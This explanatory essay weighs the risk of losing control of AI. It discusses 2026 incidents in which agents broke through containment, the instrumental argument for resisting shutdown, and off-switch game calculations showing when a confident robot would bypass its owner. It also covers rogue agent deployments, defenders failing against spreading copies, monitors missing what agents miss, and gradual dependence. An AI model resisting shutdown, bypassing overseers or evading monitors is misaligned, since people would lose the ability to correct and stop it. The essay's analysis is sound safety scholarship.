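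The Indian Express says the case for loss of control would be stronger if agents pursued their own goals, resisted attempts to stop them, or repeatedly broke through controls meant to contain them. Agents arguably met the last condition between May and July. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that OpenAI's controls were inadequate, and the newspaper says that the case for slowing AI development would become much stronger only if systems defeated "serious attempts" to control them. This test is fair only if someone says beforehand which attempts count as serious. Otherwise, people could treat every escape as proof that the controls weren't serious enough.

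Hobbhahn says the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable. If a developer trained an agent to stay within its limits, and outsiders found that it did so even on impossible tasks, that would be good evidence against his view that the problem is hard to fix.

Cotra would see it as a further step if agents secretly kept themselves running inside an AI company and interfered with the systems meant to find them. Such a case would satisfy much of what the sceptics ask for, but it would also be the hardest to get evidence of. Narayanan and Kapoor take some comfort from the 2026 agents' incompetence at hiding their traces. That incompetence is good reason to think people noticed the clumsy agents, but it is weaker evidence that there were no others.

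## Does being able to halt today's systems remove the risk from later ones?

Even if investigators proved that people could have stopped every AI system running in 2026 in time to prevent serious harm, the risk of loss of control could still be large. That risk is the chance that people will lose this ability later. Their ability now is relevant but doesn't settle the question, just as a man of 40 who can climb the stairs to his flat may not manage them at 80.

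A small chance each year can add up. If people had a 2% chance every year of permanently losing the ability to stop advanced AI, the chance that they would still have it after 20 years would be:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The chance of losing the ability to switch the system off in that time would be about one in three. People could truthfully say "we can switch it off" until the year they lost that ability.

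A record of successfully stopping AI systems is some evidence that the risk is low. If the systems stayed the same, each year of success would be a reason to lower the estimate. But developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones and giving them more to do, so a record with one generation is weaker evidence about the next.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. Society can be in this state before anything has gone wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to push society into this state unless people manage that pressure carefully, and they think society would be highly likely to face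 a threat of loss of control at some point.

They give no probability, and their conclusion depends on how the chance of a trigger changes over time. If the yearly chance started at 2% but halved every year, the total chance would stay below 4% however long people waited. The long-term risk therefore depends largely on whether safeguards improve faster than AI systems become dangerous.

### Would an AI have any reason to avoid shutdown?

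Animals fear death because evolution favoured those that did, but AI developers have no obvious reason to give their software that instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, for the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself.

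The usual reply comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that a system doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid shutdown, only a goal that it can't achieve while switched off. Stuart Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot fetching coffee may be indifferent to its own existence, but it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way. It therefore has the same kind of reason to avoid the off switch as to avoid falling down the stairs.

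The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea under the name "instrumental convergence". Systems with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same means, including survival and resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. A machine that makes paper clips and one that cures diseases could both have a reason to stay switched on.

The argument has several premises, and each can fail:

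- the system chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal
- shutdown would make the goal less likely
- the system understands this and can do something about it
- resisting would help the goal more than it would harm it

A program that only sorts photographs doesn't meet the third condition. The July agents often didn't meet the second, because an agent could get its score only after it had shut down. But an agent with an open-ended goal, such as keeping a company profitable, would never reach a point where shutting down helped. People have some influence over the last condition. If they usually catch systems that interfere with an off switch, interfering becomes a poor way to achieve a goal.

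LeCun is therefore right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a wish to survive, but resistance to shutdown can arise without being explicitly programmed. A defender of his view could answer that developers should build acceptance of shutdown into the goal itself. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a theoretical way to adjust an agent's goal so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent could disable the switch, which would be dangerous, or keep switching itself off, which would make it useless to its owner.

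### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, proposed a different solution, which is to make the machine unsure of what people want. They tested the idea with a simple game between a robot and a person. The robot is trying to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It moves first and has three options:

- act without asking, which includes disabling the off switch
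- switch itself off
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off

For example, suppose a robot gardener is considering cutting down an old tree. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the owner would like more light, which would make the action worth +10 to her. There is a 0.4 probability that she loves the tree, which would make it worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If she knows what she wants and always chooses accordingly, the robot's options have these average values:

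Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch off: 0

Wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because she allows the action when it would be worth 10 and stops it when it would be worth −20. The off switch therefore helps the robot do what it is trying to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is better than either alternative whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad and the person always decides correctly, even if the robot is very confident that the action is good.

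This result depends on the person's knowledge. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whatever the tree was worth, then waiting would be worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0 = −1, which is worse than switching itself off. A robot that regarded its owner's decisions as random would gain nothing by waiting for them.

The result also changes if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is certain that cutting down the tree is worth +10, but the owner wrongly stops it one time in ten. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while acting is worth 10. The robot does better by bypassing her, even though its only goal is still her benefit.

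The next table shows how the robot's confidence affects the comparison. In the last column, the owner makes the wrong decision one time in ten, for good and bad actions alike.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act without asking | Wait for an owner who never errs | Wait for an owner who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
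| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. It disappears only at certainty if the owner is infallible, but earlier if the owner can make mistakes. If *p* is the robot's confidence, acting is worth 30*p* − 20 and waiting is worth 11*p* − 2. These are equal when *p* is 18/19, so a robot more than about 95% confident would cut down the tree without asking.

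An AI would sometimes be right to keep a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. However, a very capable AI might think of adults the same way. It might be right that they make more mistakes than it does, but an overconfident AI would reach the same conclusion, and the off switch is there for cases where the AI is wrong.

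Real people's error rates vary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to other beliefs and other kinds of human error. In its model, chance sets the action's value at the start of the game, and only the person sees it.

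Both versions assume that the robot's objective is the person's good. If the gardener's goal were to cut down trees, it would learn nothing relevant to that goal from the owner's decision, and waiting would only risk losing the chance to cut one down. So the game describes a kind of AI that would accept shutdown, but developers would still have to find a way to build one.

The game also assumes that the person understands what the robot is about to do, which OpenAI's staff did not in July. It covers a single decision, with one person and one robot, and the person's decision is the robot's only way of learning what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. For example, the gardener might lock the shed door, read its owner's diary, and cut down the tree if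 the owner had complained there about the shade.

Designers also cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. More uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. A company that wanted extra safety would therefore have to sell a less useful product, especially if the product was an agent that could do many different things.

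### Could later systems be harder to stop?

Some leading AI models resist shutdown in some situations, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that most of the results for twelve other models may well be evidence against widespread resistance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust. It expects such deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months".

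*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations now, that some future ones probably will without substantial intervention, and that some will do so even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept the first two and doubt the third. A model that blocks a shutdown command to finish a set of puzzles might stop resisting if people's lives were clearly at stake. However, according to the instrumental argument, a system has the strongest reason to resist when shutdown would set back its goal the most, and this might be when the stakes for people are also high.

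Resistance to shutdown also has to succeed. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, the agents it assessed couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. This is good evidence that companies could still stop their agents in early 2026. But a company will make such an effort only if it suspects that a rogue deployment exists.

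Such an effort could quite suddenly stop working. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies of an agent are running on computers around the world. Every day defenders remove 30% of them, and then the remaining copies increase by 20%. The number of copies is multiplied by 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 each day, so the defenders remove nearly all of them within about 40 days. If the defenders could remove only 15% a day, the multiplier would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, and the number would slowly grow. The defenders could still stop any copy they found, and would switch off at least 150 every day, but they would never stop them all.

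The figures are invented, but any system that could spread would have a similar threshold. This also means that defenders who succeed comfortably in one incident may learn little from it about how close they are to failing. To estimate that, they would need to know how fast the agents could spread and how much faster the defenders could work.

### Could people become too dependent to stop AI?

An AI system can become practically impossible to stop even if it never resists. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small changes, without hostile AI or any single leap in AI ability. These institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did more of the work and the thinking,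 the institutions would need people less and might respond to them less.

Imagine a government that starts using AI to pay pensions. In the first year, 2,000 clerks could take over from it within a day. The system works well and is cheaper than the clerks, so the government doesn't replace those who retire, and after ten years none are left. Then somebody discovers that the system has been wrongly cutting one pension in a hundred.

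In the first year, the minister could have switched the system off and asked the clerks to pay everyone until engineers had fixed it. Now switching it off would stop the other 99 pensions as well. The minister leaves it running, which may even be the right decision. Each year's saving made sense by itself, and nobody decided to give up the ability to stop the system.

The government could have paid a few hundred clerks to keep practising. A company would find it harder to do the same, because a competitor without a fallback would have lower costs. So Kulveit and colleagues don't expect individual caution to be enough. They call for research, regulation and international coordination, including ways to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's influence.

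Chin and colleagues compare this account with the philosopher Adam Bales's, which distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AI undermines people's ability to get things they want, and in disenfranchisement, it plays the main part in determining humanity's future. An off switch is most obviously useful against domination, because there is a system to switch off and a clear reason to do it. Disenfranchisement might result from millions of ordinary decisions to take an AI's advice, without any one system or moment that called for a shutdown.

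A slow process should give people more time to change course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account among others, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for ten years, people might have time to rebuild skills and rewrite laws. Countries have also escaped deep dependence before. Germany got more than half of its imported gas from Russia in 2021 but very little two years later, although the change was expensive.

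Germany, however, could buy gas from other countries, while the pensions minister has no other clerks to hire. The German government also kept the power to make the change. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would be losing political influence along with economic influence, so the longer they waited, the less able they would be to insist on a reversal. A reversal therefore depends largely on people noticing what they are losing while they can still act.

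### Can control keep pace?

By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor say on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI's abilities, provided that people invest in it and companies adopt it. Control in their sense works from outside the AI system, so it needn't depend on the system's goals. This partly answers the instrumental argument.

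They want investment so that researchers can find better ways to control more capable agents, engineers can turn what researchers already know into usable tools, and companies can reorganise so that staff use those tools. Reorganising would probably have helped most in July, when, in their view, OpenAI didn't use known methods. They argue that controlling AI should become both a profession and a part of every job, as cybersecurity has. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves, which would slow down companies that now "move fast and break things".

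This could also help with dependence if part of every job involved keeping enough skill to notice an AI's mistakes and work without it for a while. The pensions department would then still have some clerks, but it would be paying for them mainly as a precaution, and anyone looking for savings would be tempted to cut their jobs first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also rests on what they call the continuity hypothesis. They expect dangerous behaviour to appear in mild forms before severe ones, giving people time to react. The 2026 incidents fit this so far. The agents were still far from doing serious harm when their behaviour became widely known, and the public reaction was fierce. Narayanan and Kapoor say it remains to be seen whether companies will change as a result, which they regard as a test of how useful their view is.

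They also do not accept that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They prefer to identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. For instance, if hospitals quickly fixed flaws in their software, an agent that nobody could stop would do less damage to them. Society needs such defences anyway, because neither alignment nor control protects it from people who deliberately use AI to cause harm.

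Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is conditional, so someone can agree with it and still think the risk is high. Suppose there is an 80% chance that companies and governments invest enough in control. If they do, the chance of a serious loss of control is 5%, and if they don't, it is 50%. The total risk is:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04 + 0.10 = 14%

Most of that risk comes from the possibility that people won't do what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They have reason to take this possibility seriously, because they had expected companies to take better precautions before the incidents. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they had paid too little attention to how uneven its abilities are. This second mistake is a bigger problem for their forecast, because whether control keeps pace depends partly on how quickly those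 abilities improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, went further, arguing that staying in control did not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", but accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct. The 2026 essay's call for new research brings the two positions closer, but Narayanan and Kapoor haven't conceded that control requires a breakthrough, since steady research needn't produce one.

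Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports Senate testimony that bears on the forecast, though it was not a direct reply to it. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the hearing that agents now work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If control has to keep pace by using AI, its reliability depends partly on the technology it is meant to control. An AI monitor built from the same model as the agent might miss the same things the agent does.

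Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* calls for better monitoring and shutdown mechanisms during tests but argues that better testing won't be enough. Outside tests, models routinely have internet access, and some customers can use versions without the usual limits on hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they want control wherever legitimate businesses and consumers use agents. But for that control to exist, thousands of organisations would have to adopt the safeguards, including many with much smaller security teams than OpenAI's.

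One weakness of the continuity hypothesis is that people get early warnings partly because today's agents are bad at hiding. METR found that agents in early 2026 were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering. If agents became better at hiding before monitoring improved, mild incidents could become less visible just as severe ones became more likely, and the drop in reports would look like progress.

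Stix and colleagues also think that a society in a state of vulnerability has to prevent a trigger from causing a loss of control for as long as that state lasts. They recommend restricting where organisations use AI and what permissions it has, monitoring it, and preparing emergency plans. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach leaves more room for failure, because they expect people to learn from small incidents. Aviation became much safer this way, as investigators studied each crash and airlines changed what they did. That works for AI only if people can still make changes after each failure.
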